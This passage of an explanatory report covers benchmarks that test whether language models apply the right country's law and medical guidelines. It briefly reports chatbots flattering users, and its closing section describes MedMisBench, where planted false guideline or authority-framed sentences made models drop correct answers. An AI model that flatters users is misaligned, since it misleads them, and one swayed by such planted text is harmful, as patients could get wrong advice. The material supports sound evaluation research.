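Bergamaschi and colleagues also used this method to compare older and newer US editions of the same topic. BMJ revised 283 US topics between December 2025 and September 2026, and 140 of them, about 40% of the 354 US topics in the collection, contained changes that would affect a patient's care. These 140 topics produced 630 cases, each with a current answer and a superseded one. The checking stage for these cases used Google Search results as well as BMJ's text.

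One case is a 57-year-old man with stage 1 hypertension. The 2025 US guideline introduced a new risk calculator, PREVENT, and lowered the ten-year risk at which doctors should start drugs for this condition from 10% to 7.5%. The man's risk is 8.4% on PREVENT and 8.1% on the old calculator. Under the old rule he should only change his lifestyle, but under the new rule he should also start medication. Both scores fall between the two thresholds, so a model that uses the old calculator can still reach the right answer if it knows the new threshold.

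The case also shows that a reference work can lag behind the guideline it summarises. The American societies issued the new guideline in August 2025, but the edition BMJ had online in December apparently still contained the old threshold. An answer key taken from that edition would already have been out of date.

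## Building legal questions with the same facts under several legal systems

A legal equivalent of the BMJ pairs would be a set of questions about how several legal systems resolve the same dispute. Most legal benchmarks can't supply such questions because they are based mainly on one country's law.

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 tasks that lean towards US federal law, although one set covers citizenship rules in about 190 countries. Fei, Shen and colleagues built *LawBench* (2023) from 20 tasks on Chinese law, arguing that legal systems differ enough to need separate standards. Chen, Yeh and colleagues collected more than 16,000 multiple-choice questions from official exams in Taiwan for *TW-LegalBench* (2026), and 92.3% of the questions are about domestic law.

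Some benchmarks cover several legal systems but use different facts for each. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) took its questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich and labelled each one Swiss, international or generic. Models did worse on the Swiss questions, perhaps because they know less Swiss law or because those questions are harder. *DLawBench* (2026) has 264 cases under Chinese law and 197 under US law, but the two sets come from separate court records.

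*Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) comes closer by setting the same kinds of task in several countries. In one task, a model reads a court decision and identifies the type of court that issued it. The decisions come from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania, and an earlier benchmark covers Ukraine. Ovcharov describes the tasks as "identical in definition, not in content", because each country supplies its own decisions and has its own types of court. A lower score for Poland than for France could therefore come from differences between the documents.

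### Starting from a practical problem

Comparative lawyers have a method for this called functionalism. They start from a practical problem and compare how each legal system solves it, without assuming that laws with similar names serve the same purpose.

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models. They rewrote 100 requests for legal advice from Reddit as short scenarios and removed words that revealed the place, such as "DMV", an American name for the office that licenses drivers. They then set each scenario in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and asked three models from late 2024 to name and summarise a law that applied. Lawyers found errors in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney.

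Those models are now well out of date, but the design is still useful. One limitation, which applies to any test of this kind, is that the same facts aren't equally difficult everywhere. The answers for Los Angeles cited 37 different laws and those for London 78, so a model may need to know more statutes to handle the same problems in London. Curran and colleagues also had no answer key, and they checked only whether the model had summarised the law correctly, not whether it had resolved the dispute.

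### How CrossLex builds a question

CrossLex (Yang and colleagues, August 2026), the benchmark that includes the example of the teenager's online membership, adds an answer key for each legal system. It covers 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law in China, California and Germany.

The 55 issues are aligned by function, meaning that all three jurisdictions have to deal with the same legal problem, even if their rules use different terms and lead to different results. For each issue, the team recorded each jurisdiction's rule, the expected outcome and the legal sources that support it. They also listed the facts that could vary and the mistakes a model might plausibly make.

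The team varied the facts to produce seven versions of each issue, or 385 "fact groups" in total. The facts name no country, and for each issue the team kept a list of forbidden terms that would reveal one. If the facts mentioned a German court, for example, a model might favour German law even when the question was about California.

Ovcharov's results show how much such clues can matter. One task asks what type of document a Dutch court issued, and the text often includes the answer. A simple keyword search was right 96% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common type. When Ovcharov masked the revealing words, one model's accuracy fell from 100% to 52%. A list of forbidden terms only catches the clues someone thought of, so a builder should also test whether a person or a model can guess the country from the facts alone.

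A language model, Qwen-3.6-Plus, then wrote the questions and answer options. Many wrong options swap rules between jurisdictions, so a question about Germany might include the outcome under Californian law. Others reverse the correct outcome, state a rule too broadly or confuse the legal sources. The swapped rules are the most informative, because a model that chooses one has probably applied another jurisdiction's rule.

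Next, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro answered each question without seeing the proposed answer. A question passed only if all three models agreed and cited suitable legal sources. Two legally trained reviewers then checked each question independently. The team assigned reviewers according to their knowledge of the jurisdiction and used the official sources to settle disagreements. This left 6,149 questions.

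The agreement rule removes many ambiguous questions, but it probably also removes good ones that models find hard. If one of the three models had applied Californian law to a German case, the rule would have removed the question, even though it tested what the benchmark is meant to measure. A benchmark builder could avoid this by also sending the disputed questions to the lawyers.

### Three tasks and a combined score

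CrossLex uses the facts in three ways.

| Task | What the model does | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Single | Chooses the outcome under one named jurisdiction | That outcome |
| Joint | Chooses one option that states the outcomes for China, California and Germany together | The option with all three right |
| Matching | Assigns a conclusion from a shared list to each jurisdiction | All three assignments |

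In every task, the model must also cite the laws that support its answer. Yang and colleagues score the citations with F1, a standard measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary sources. It equals twice the number of matching sources, divided by the sum of the number the model cited and the number in the answer key. If the key lists three sources and the model cites only one of them, F1 is 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.5.

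Their main measure, Grounded Joint, scores the answer and its citations together. Each question's score is its citation F1 if the answer is right and zero if it's wrong, and Grounded Joint is the average over all questions. Here is an invented example with four questions.

| Question | Answer | Sources cited | Sources in key | Matching sources | Citation F1 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
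| 1 | Right | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Right | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Right | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model got 75% of the answers right, and its citation F1 averaged 62.5%. Its Grounded Joint score is 1.5 ÷ 4, or 37.5%, because it seldom had both the right answer and the right sources. A score can be low even when the citation is adequate. On the second question, the model cited one correct statute, which may be enough to support the answer, but it lost half the credit for leaving out the other two.

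### Results

| Model | Single | Joint | Matching | Grounded Joint, average of three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% | 47.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8% | 86.6% | 30.4% | 34.1% |
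| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% | 29.3% |

The best models have almost no room to improve on the single and joint tasks. GPT-5.6 scored 99.6% on the single task, apparently by answering 230 of 231 questions correctly, since the published percentages fit a test set with 77 questions per jurisdiction. The agreement rule may have contributed to these scores. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are successors of models that had to agree on every question, so the test was easier for them than a random sample of legal questions would have been.

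The citations are much weaker than the answers. On the single task, GPT-5.6 got nearly every answer right, but its Grounded Joint score was only 59.8%.

Most models did about as well on the joint task as on the single task, or better, even though the joint task involves three legal systems. They probably didn't need to know all three. If only one option gives the right outcome for California, a model that knows Californian law can choose it without knowing any German law. Qwen3-8B, a small model, got 57.1% of the single questions about Germany right but 89.2% of the joint questions. If every joint question had required knowledge of German law, its joint score should have been much lower.

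A builder can prevent this by offering every combination of outcomes. With two possible outcomes in each of three jurisdictions, there are eight options, and a model has to get all three jurisdictions right to choose the correct one. Fan and colleagues tested the effect of adding options, using questions that ask which of five legal statements are true and so have 32 possible answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.6% right when it saw four of the answers and 35.6% when it saw all 32. Random guessing would get 25% and about 3%, so part of the drop comes from fewer lucky guesses, but the shorter lists probably also let the model use partial knowledge to rule out options.

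### Testing the "binding gap"

Yang and colleagues call the drop on the matching task a "binding gap". They say models can recognise plausible legal conclusions but fail to connect each one to the right legal system. This would be a serious weakness in a tool for lawyers who work across borders.

The explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.6 very well. The single task already requires a model to connect a conclusion to a jurisdiction, often while rejecting another jurisdiction's rule, and GPT-5.6 made only one mistake on it. Comparing its overall score on the matching task with its score for each jurisdiction also shows an odd pattern. The following analysis is an interpretation of the published results table, not a claim that Yang and colleagues make.

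GPT-5.6 assigned the right conclusion to China in 47.6% of the matching questions, to California in 46.6% and to Germany in 50.7%. If these errors were independent, it would have got all three right in about 11% of the questions (0.476 × 0.466 × 0.507), but it did so in 43.7%. The model therefore tended to get all three right or all three wrong. The published scores imply that it got none right in about 43–49% of the questions.

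A model that knew the three outcomes but confused two of the countries would still get the third one right. Confusing countries should therefore produce many partly correct answers, but GPT-5.6 gave few.

The citation results support the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues report the average citation F1 and the Grounded Joint score, which counts citations only when the answer is right. The difference between the two scores shows how good the citations were when the answer was wrong.

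| Model | All three right | Expected if errors were independent | None right | Citation F1, right answers | Citation F1, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 43.7% | 11% | 43–49% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 9% | 48–54% | 53% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.9% | 84% | 0–2% | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 71.8% | 67% | 0–4% | 48% | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.7% | 57% | 0–7% | 51% | 48% |

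These calculations assume that all the matching scores are averages over the same questions. When Claude, Qwen and GLM answered wrongly, they usually had at least one jurisdiction right, and their citations were almost as good as when they answered correctly. They seem to have found the relevant laws but assigned one or two conclusions to the wrong jurisdiction. Yang and colleagues call this a binding gap.

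When GPT-5.6 and Gemini answered wrongly, they usually got no jurisdiction right and gave almost no correct citations. This is likely because many of their answers were empty, cut off or in a format the scoring program couldn't read. That would also explain why they failed on questions that their predecessors had agreed on during construction. The table can't prove this, and the matching task may have confused the models instead.

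The scoring program in an earlier release of Multi-Legal-Bench marked answers wrong if they contained accented letters, which lowered accuracy on one Czech task by up to 90 percentage points. AusClinBench had a similar but smaller problem with underscores and dashes.

Even for the other models, part of the gap may come from the task's design. Qwen3.7-Max answered all the single questions about China correctly and 93.5% of those about Germany. On the matching task, it scored 79.5% on China and 94.4% on Germany. The order of the jurisdictions or the wording of the conclusions might explain this reversal, which is hard to attribute to the model's knowledge of Chinese law.

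A builder who wants to measure binding should therefore report unreadable answers separately from wrong ones and change the order of the jurisdictions between runs. It also helps to ask about each jurisdiction in a separate prompt, using the same list of conclusions. If the model then gets all three right, it can match each conclusion to its jurisdiction and has trouble only when it has to answer for all three at once. Yang and colleagues plan to release their materials once their paper is accepted, and the models' raw answers would settle much of the question.

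### What retrieval and training change

Yang and colleagues also tried giving models the relevant law. Their retrieval system identified the jurisdiction, searched that jurisdiction's legal texts by keyword and added the best matches to the prompt. Retrieval improved the choice of answer in some settings but raised the Grounded Joint scores only slightly. The models had little room to improve their accuracy on the single and joint tasks, so the small improvement in their citations is more informative. The keyword search may have missed the right statute, particularly since the sources are in three languages, or the models may have been given the statute and not used it.

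Fine-tuning small models on the CrossLex training questions helped more. The fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes little compute because it adjusts only a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. The models' citation and Grounded Joint scores rose substantially, and some of the models did better than much larger commercial ones.

However, this doesn't show that the small models learned to tell legal systems apart in general. Yang and colleagues kept all questions from the same fact group in either the training set or the test set, but each legal issue has seven fact groups, which could be split between the two. A model could learn which statutes go with contracts by minors from one fact group and then cite them in another. A stricter test would leave whole issues out of training, and a still stricter one would leave out a jurisdiction.

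### One question in many states

Comparisons within one country can cover far more jurisdictions. The US Department of Labor publishes tables that compare the states' unemployment insurance laws, and *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) turned them into a benchmark called LaborBench. The benchmark turns a column in a table into a question and repeats it for each state. The questions have no detailed facts, but only the state changes between versions of the same question.

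Official tables can be wrong too. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested a legal research tool called STARA on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench, and it scored 83%. When they checked its apparent mistakes against the state laws, they found that the department's lawyers had missed many provisions. Correcting the answer key raised the score to 92%. They checked only the answers where STARA disagreed with the key, so the corrections could raise its score but not lower it.

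One question is whether a state lets unemployed people start a business while they keep receiving benefits. The official table listed ten states, and STARA found five more. Maryland and Vermont had active programmes. California and Washington had laws that allowed such a programme, but neither was running one. Minnesota had a programme that served the same function under a different name. Minnesota's place on the list depends on whether the question is about a programme's function or its legal label, so a builder who matches issues by function should say so in the question.

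Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, used a similar design to find out where wrong answers come from. Feng asked models for three income limits in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, in each of the 50 states and Washington, DC, which makes 153 questions. Because the answers are numbers, Feng could compare each wrong answer with every other state's limit. On 25 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current limit in both runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 10. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's limit for infants, 405% of the federal poverty level, when asked about New Mexico.

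Those counts would have been 47 and 37 if Feng had treated every match with another state as a foreign rule. Many of the numbers were also old limits from the right state, or the same limit calculated in another official way. Claude's answer of 41% for parents in Oklahoma matches Iowa's current limit, but it was also Oklahoma's limit in 2018, so it could be a foreign rule or an outdated one.

Feng counted an answer as another state's only if it didn't match any of the right state's figures back to 2018. The counts fell to 15 and 8 under a stricter check that also excluded answers matching any other number in the right state's official records. The remaining matches could still be coincidences, since many states share the same limits. Both models answered without search and with little or no reasoning, so they might make fewer of these errors in normal use.

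CrossLex can't separate foreign rules from superseded ones in this way unless its builders also record each jurisdiction's earlier laws.

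## Grading answers when the question names no country

The BMJ and CrossLex cases specify which jurisdiction's rules to apply, but people who ask a chatbot for help often leave that out. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a report that accountants in Canada had to correct AI advice that applied US tax rules to Canadians. A benchmark can test for this problem by leaving out the country. The answer key then can't be one country's rule, so the grader has to know which kinds of response to accept.

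### Acceptable responses and what they cost

| Response | When it helps most | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask where the user is | The rules differ a lot and a mistake would be expensive | An extra message, and no help until the user replies |
| Answer for several countries | A few rules cover most of the likely users | A longer answer, with more rules that could be wrong |
| Answer for one country and say which | One country is much likelier than the rest, or the user needs something now | Little help for users elsewhere, who may also overlook the label |

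When the question names no country, a model can, for example, give the US rule, say that it is the US rule, and ask where the user lives. Wang and Suresh recommend naming the country at the start of the answer, before the rule. They also warn that frequent questions from the model can burden newcomers to a country, who may not know the local terms.

Asking for the user's country first is a bad idea in an emergency. A model should tell someone with crushing chest pain to call the local ambulance number immediately, and can add the numbers for a few countries, labeled by country. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a test in which most chatbots instead gave a person in crisis US emergency numbers. Scienceline, apparently reporting on the same test, says that 23 chatbots suggested emergency care and 18 of them first gave a number for the wrong country. Even after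 the researchers supplied a location, only just over half of the chatbots gave the right number, so some had lacked that number as well as the location.

Graders should count an answer as a failure if it applies one country's rules without saying so. A worker in Leeds who reads "Your employer doesn't have to give notice" may believe it. If the answer said that this is usually true in the United States, she would know that she needs a different one.

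If a default country is right for most users, asking everyone which country they mean wastes the majority's time. An answer can still name the country it assumes, which takes only a few words. Some users also dislike the assumption. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators were uncomfortable when a chatbot assumed that they were in a place such as the US.

### The Brown University audit

Wang and Suresh of Brown University measured which countries models default to. They wrote 60 prompts on subjects such as taxes, pensions, labour rights and food safety, and removed country names, statutes and agencies. Each prompt is a short noun phrase, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage".

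They gave English and Chinese versions to seven models. Four came from US developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. They tested each model with no system prompt, with a request to be helpful, direct and concise, and with an instruction to "give only one answer". This produced 60 × 2 × 7 × 3 = 2,520 responses.

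One bilingual annotator labelled every response by hand, without knowing which model had written it. The label recorded whether the response mainly used the rules of the US, China or another single jurisdiction, compared several jurisdictions, or stayed generic. Refusals and off-topic answers had their own label. A second person labelled 150 of the responses and agreed with the first on 83.3% of them.

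The table below combines all seven models. Wang and Suresh report the 74.5% and 53.3% themselves, and the other figures follow from their separate results for US and Chinese models.

| System prompt | Language | US rules | China's rules | Another jurisdiction | Several | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| None | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
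| Be helpful | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| Be helpful | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| Give one answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Give one answer | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

Without a system prompt, about 72% of the English responses and 48% of the Chinese ones compared countries or stayed generic. An instruction to give one answer tripled the share of English responses that used US rules but hardly changed the Chinese responses, about half of which used China's rules regardless of the instructions.

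Wang and Suresh summarise the effect of language with two gaps:

- China gap = share of Chinese prompts answered with China's rules − share of English prompts answered with China's rules
- US gap = share of English prompts answered with US rules − share of Chinese prompts answered with US rules

For example, the US-developed models with no system prompt used China's rules for 42.9% of prompts in Chinese and 0.4% of those in English, so their China gap is 42.5 percentage points. The uncertainty range is wide, from 17.1 to 65.0 points, partly because this group contains only four models. But both gaps were positive for all seven models under every system prompt, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

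A model that silently applied US rules to every prompt in both languages would have a gap of zero, so a small gap isn't necessarily good. Anyone who reports the gaps should also report how often the model chose each country.

### What the audit leaves open

The 74.5% includes both stated and silent assumptions about the country, so it is not a rate of silent assumptions. A response that began "In the United States" received the same label as one that mentioned the US tax agency without naming the country, although only the second should count as a failure. No label covers responses that ask the user a question. An instruction to give one answer also makes a model less likely to ask a question or compare countries, so the results under that instruction show which country a model favours more than how it would normally behave.

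The prompts are also unlike most real questions. "Unemployment insurance and its coverage" reads like an encyclopedia title, and a general overview is a reasonable reply. Someone who writes "I lost my job yesterday, what can I claim?" wants a rule, and models might answer that kind of question with one country's rules more often.

The audit wasn't designed to explain why language has this effect. The cause could be the training data, human feedback, hidden instructions from the companies that run the models, or differences in wording between the two versions. One Chinese prompt uses *xingzheng fuyi* (administrative reconsideration), the name of a procedure in mainland Chinese law, so at least some of the Chinese prompts may contain a clue about the country that the English ones lack. The audit also covers only two languages, and three of the seven models have only eight or nine billion parameters.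 Larger or newer models may do better when a question names no country.

*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a study of real questions, comes closer to measuring unstated assumptions. The researchers collected 3,077 information-seeking questions that people had asked chatbots and graded the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. An answer failed the test for US bias if it treated American institutions or rules as universal when the question named no country, and passed if it clearly said that the information was specific to the US.

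About 9% of answers failed, but that figure covers all the questions, including many whose answers are much the same everywhere, such as one about foods high in protein. The failure rate on country-dependent questions alone is probably higher. *LUCid* (2026) looked only at questions where location matters and found that most answers assumed a Western country when the model had no information about the user.

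Ceron and colleagues found that the overall failure rate rose from 9.13% to 13.13% when models could search the web, though Gemini's rate fell. These figures need some caution because, according to the paper's text, search reduced flattery of the user, but in its table flattery doubled.

### Which clues settle the country

A question can identify a country without naming it. Ceron and colleagues accept the names of states, government forms, public programmes and institutions as evidence of the country, along with currency if the context supports it. Their examples include the NHS for Britain and Medicare for the United States. But Australia's public health insurance is also called Medicare, so a question that mentions only Medicare could come from either country.

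Most clues rule out some countries without leaving just one. A practical test is whether the same answer is correct in all the remaining jurisdictions. For example, someone who mentions calling 911 is probably in the US or Canada. This is enough to tell them how to reach an ambulance, but not how much notice an employer must give.

| Clue | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency number, such as 911 | The US or Canada | Which country's or province's law applies |
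| A drug name, such as paracetamol | Probably not the US | Britain, India, Australia and many other countries |
| A unit, such as blood sugar in mmol/L | Probably not the US | Britain, Canada, Australia and others |
| An agency or programme, such as the NHS | The UK | Differences between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland |
| The user's location, from a device or account | Where the user is now | Whether the question is about that place |

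Location is usually the best of these clues. ChatGPT already uses it to choose which crisis helplines to show, according to OpenAI's *Crisis helpline support in ChatGPT*. For an employment question, though, the country where the person works matters more than where they are typing. A tourist asking about a job at home would get the wrong law if the model relied on location. If a product gives its model the user's location, the grader needs it too, or a correct local answer will look like an unstated assumption.

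Language is a much weaker clue, partly because migrants often ask questions in their first language. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, shows how much it can still influence a model. Wong described the same patient to Gemini 3.5 Flash 30 times in each of six languages: someone who had had a headache for two weeks, with nausea and increasingly blurred vision.

The model rated the case about equally severe in every language, but it recommended an emergency room in 30% of the English and Arabic runs and in none of the Japanese or Hindi runs. Adding a sentence saying the patient was in the United States raised the share for Chinese runs from 20% to 96.7%. Saying the patient was in Tokyo lowered the share for English runs from 30% to 6.7%.

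Wong concludes that the model infers the country from the language and follows that country's customs. This probably explains part of the result, but not all of it, because the six languages gave different results even when every prompt placed the patient in the US. The share of answers recommending the emergency room ranged from 40% in English to 96.7% in Chinese. The experiment used only one model and one patient, and no doctors judged what the right advice was in each country.

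### How HealthBench handles missing context

HealthBench grades each reply against a rubric, a list of criteria for that conversation. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the most points it could have earned. Negative scores are set to zero.

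Two of HealthBench's seven themes are relevant to questions that name no country. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) explains that "context seeking" tests whether a model notices that important details are missing and asks for them, while "global health" tests whether it adapts advice to local resources, diseases and norms. Context seeking contains 594 conversations and global health contains 1,098. Hisada and colleagues (2025) reproduce figures showing that GPT-4.1 scored 0.377 on context seeking and 0.398 on global health, compared with 0.479 overall.

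HealthBench also labels individual criteria by the skill they test. One skill, context awareness, covers both asking for missing information and using clues already in the conversation. In the 2026 Japanese adaptation, Hisada and colleagues found that context awareness was the weakest of five skills, averaging 0.379 across 18 models, compared with 0.505 for accuracy. The missing information may be a symptom or the patient's age rather than a country, so these scores don't show how often models ask where the user is.

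The rubrics can also reward a model for not asking for more context. Ravichandran and colleagues describe a clinician whose patient has drug-resistant tuberculosis and falling oxygen levels. Their own company's assistant lost five points because it didn't tell the clinician to get emergency help, but earned five for not seeking unnecessary context. The second criterion is sensible because a model that answers every emergency with questions could do harm.

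Some of the criteria assume a particular country's standards when the question names no country, which is a mistake graders should penalise in answers. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey and colleagues (2025) used HealthBench to test Myna Bolo, a chatbot for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. One question asks whether breastfeeding in public is legal, without naming a country. The chatbot replied that India has no law against it and suggested using a shawl for privacy. The reply lost credit because the rubric required it to mention American legal protections and to say that laws vary between countries.

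When the user's location is unknown, it is reasonable to require a reply to say that laws vary. Requiring it to mention American law is unreasonable, since a reply that compared India with Britain would fail. Another question is about the cost of having an IUD (a contraceptive coil) fitted, and the rubric requires the reply to discuss American insurance coverage and give a price in dollars.

Dey and colleagues argue that Myna Bolo should get credit because its answers suit the people it serves. This seems right for Myna Bolo, whose makers know that its users are in India. But a general chatbot that gave the same answers would be assuming, without saying so, that the user is in India. To be fair to both, the evaluator should state the product's country in the instructions to the model and the grader. If the product has no set country, the evaluator should accept an answer based on any country's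 standards, as long as the answer correctly says which country it applies to.

### How often models ask

Models seem to ask for missing information much less often than they could. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised many of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%. But when told only to answer, even the models most likely to ask a clarifying question did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

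Models asked clarifying questions even less often when given retrieved passages, which is a concern for products that search before answering. A model that finds an official American page may not ask which country the user means. However, the newest model tested was GPT-4.1, and a missing place was only one of several kinds of ambiguity in the test, so current models may behave differently when a question names no country.

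Telling a model to ask for clarification may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with such instructions either asked for clarification on every question or asked vague questions. They instead train the model with two rewards. One depends on whether the question was ambiguous. The other measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to the correct answer. "Can you tell me more?" would usually earn little of the second reward, while "Which country do you work in?" could earn a lot.

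Asking for clarification whenever a question lacks information would also be tiresome. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) estimates that between 16% and more than 50% of the questions in several popular benchmarks lack information needed to interpret them. Many users would rather get a sensible guess, labeled as such, than be asked to clarify nearly half the time.

### A sample rubric

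The following rubric is for country-dependent questions whose clues don't settle the country.

| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Asks for the country, or says which country or countries its rules apply to | Applies one country's rules without saying so |
| Accuracy | Every rule is correct in the country it comes from | Any rule is wrong there |
| Follow-up | Gives the right rule once the user names a country | Gives a wrong rule, or asks for the country again |

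Here it is applied to three invented answers to "How much notice must my employer give me?"

| Answer | Scope | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Usually none. Most employment is at will, so your employer can let you go without notice." | Fail: silently assumes the US | Pass |
| "In the United States, usually none, because most employment is at will. Many other countries require notice. Where do you work?" | Pass: names the country and asks | Pass |
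| "It depends on the country. Where do you work, and how long have you been there?" | Pass: asks | No rule to check yet |

The first two answers give the same American rule, and an ordinary US answer key would mark both correct, so only the scope check separates them. An answer that applied British or Indian law without saying so should fail in the same way as the first. Ceron and colleagues' rubric penalises only American defaults, so a general benchmark would need to extend that penalty to defaults to any country.

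In the follow-up, the evaluator tells the model that the user has worked in Leeds for six years, and compares the next reply with the legal minimum in Great Britain. Without this step, a model could pass by asking good questions even if it couldn't state the employment law correctly. *When and What to Ask* (2026) presents a way to turn ordinary question sets into conversations of this kind, with checkpoints for the information a model should ask for. The follow-up also exposes answers such as "It depends on your local law", which assume no country but neither give a rule nor ask which country applies. The evaluator should record these answers as unhelpful, separately from answers that silently assume a country.

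The test also needs questions where the model doesn't need to ask for the country. For each question that names no country, the test builder can add a version that names one and a similar question that has the same answer everywhere. A model that asks for the country in all three cases hasn't learned when to ask.

Graders may disagree about scope unless the instructions are very specific. Two of WildSEEK's researchers labelled a sample of answers for US bias, and their agreement was only 0.28 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Discussing the disagreements raised it to 0.40. Annotators in the Brown audit only had to say which country's rules a response used, and their kappa was 0.78. The samples were different, but judging "bias" does seem harder than naming a country. One of WildSEEK's examples of US bias is an answer about making money quickly that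 suggests American services such as DoorDash and Craigslist. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that applies a country's rules at all. It's probably better to ask graders the narrower questions of which country's rules an answer uses and whether it says so.

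## Telling misleading context from valid local information

Besides the question, a prompt often contains other material, such as a page from a web search, a clinic's protocol or something the user has read. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient with a clinic blood pressure of 135/85 has hypertension, and a search adds a guideline that puts the threshold at 130/80. The model should follow that guideline if the patient is in Ohio, but if the patient is in Leeds, it should recognise that the guideline is American and apply the English one.

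Two common kinds of test, robustness and localisation, reward opposite responses to added text. A robustness test adds text that contradicts the answer key, and the model passes if it keeps its original answer, whereas a localisation test adds a local rule that the model must follow to pass. The sentence "hypertension begins at 140/90" could appear in either test. In a robustness test with an American answer key, it would count as an attack, even though 140/90 is the English threshold and therefore the right one for a patient in Leeds.

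Some robustness tests create misleading text by changing where or when a rule applies. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), a test of legal reasoning, includes instructions for rewriting legal passages so that readers reach a wrong answer. Suggested changes include the date a rule takes effect and its jurisdictional boundaries, but the rewritten passage must still be "a valid legal context". A passage altered this way could happen to match the real law of another state, or the same state's law from last year.

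### What MedMisBench measures

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether false medical claims can make models abandon correct answers. It uses 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five existing datasets, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote a misleading sentence in support of each wrong option. In the main test, the model is given the question with one of these sentences, presented as a plain statement, a patient's claim, or a statement from an authority, such as a guideline, a discharge note or a hospital's own protocol.

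Zhou and colleagues report that one false sentence lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0% across 11 model configurations (some models ran at two levels of reasoning). The attack success rate, which is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, averaged 51.5% but varied a lot with the kind of false content.

| False content | Attack success | Could real local guidance look like this? |
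|---|---|---|
| An invented exception or contraindication | 64.1% | Yes |
| A shifted or invented threshold | 60.9% | Yes |
| A reversed relationship or order of steps | 53.4% | Sometimes, as when hospitals order tests differently |
| A symptom or other clue reinterpreted | 50.4% | Rarely |
| An irrelevant detail made to seem important | 20.9% | No |

The last column is an interpretation and isn't part of the benchmark. Framing mattered even more than content. Claims from an authority misled models in 69.5% of cases and plain statements in 65.2%, but patients' claims did so in only 18.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning set to high, was misled by 94.1% of the authority claims and 13.9% of the patients' claims.

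The most damaging claims therefore take the same form as real local guidance. Authorities do issue thresholds, such as NICE's 140/90, and exceptions, such as Australia's separate rules for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients. In one of the benchmark's false sentences, "the local sepsis protocol" requires a particular antibiotic before a confirming scan, and a real hospital might well have such a protocol. A developer could raise a model's MedMisBench score by training it to reject such text, but the model might then ignore the protocols of the hospital that bought it.

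The low figure for patients' claims isn't entirely reassuring either. A patient who says "my doctor in Leeds told me it starts at 140/90" is right about England. MedMisBench contains no true claims that contradict its answer key, so it can't show whether models would dismiss this patient too.

### Whether the added text leaves the answer correct

A changed answer is a mistake only if the original answer is still correct after the new text is added. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to reject questions whose original answer seemed unlikely to remain correct. A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers from seven countries then reviewed 89 sampled cases. The panel judged the original answer to still be the best in 75 of them (84.3%).

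The panel found the added sentence clearly false in only 65 cases (73.0%). The scoring guide contrasts a clear falsehood with "a plausible real variation that could truly change the answer", which fits a foreign rule. Zhou and colleagues say that borderline and "setting-dependent" sentences should be reviewed further or removed.

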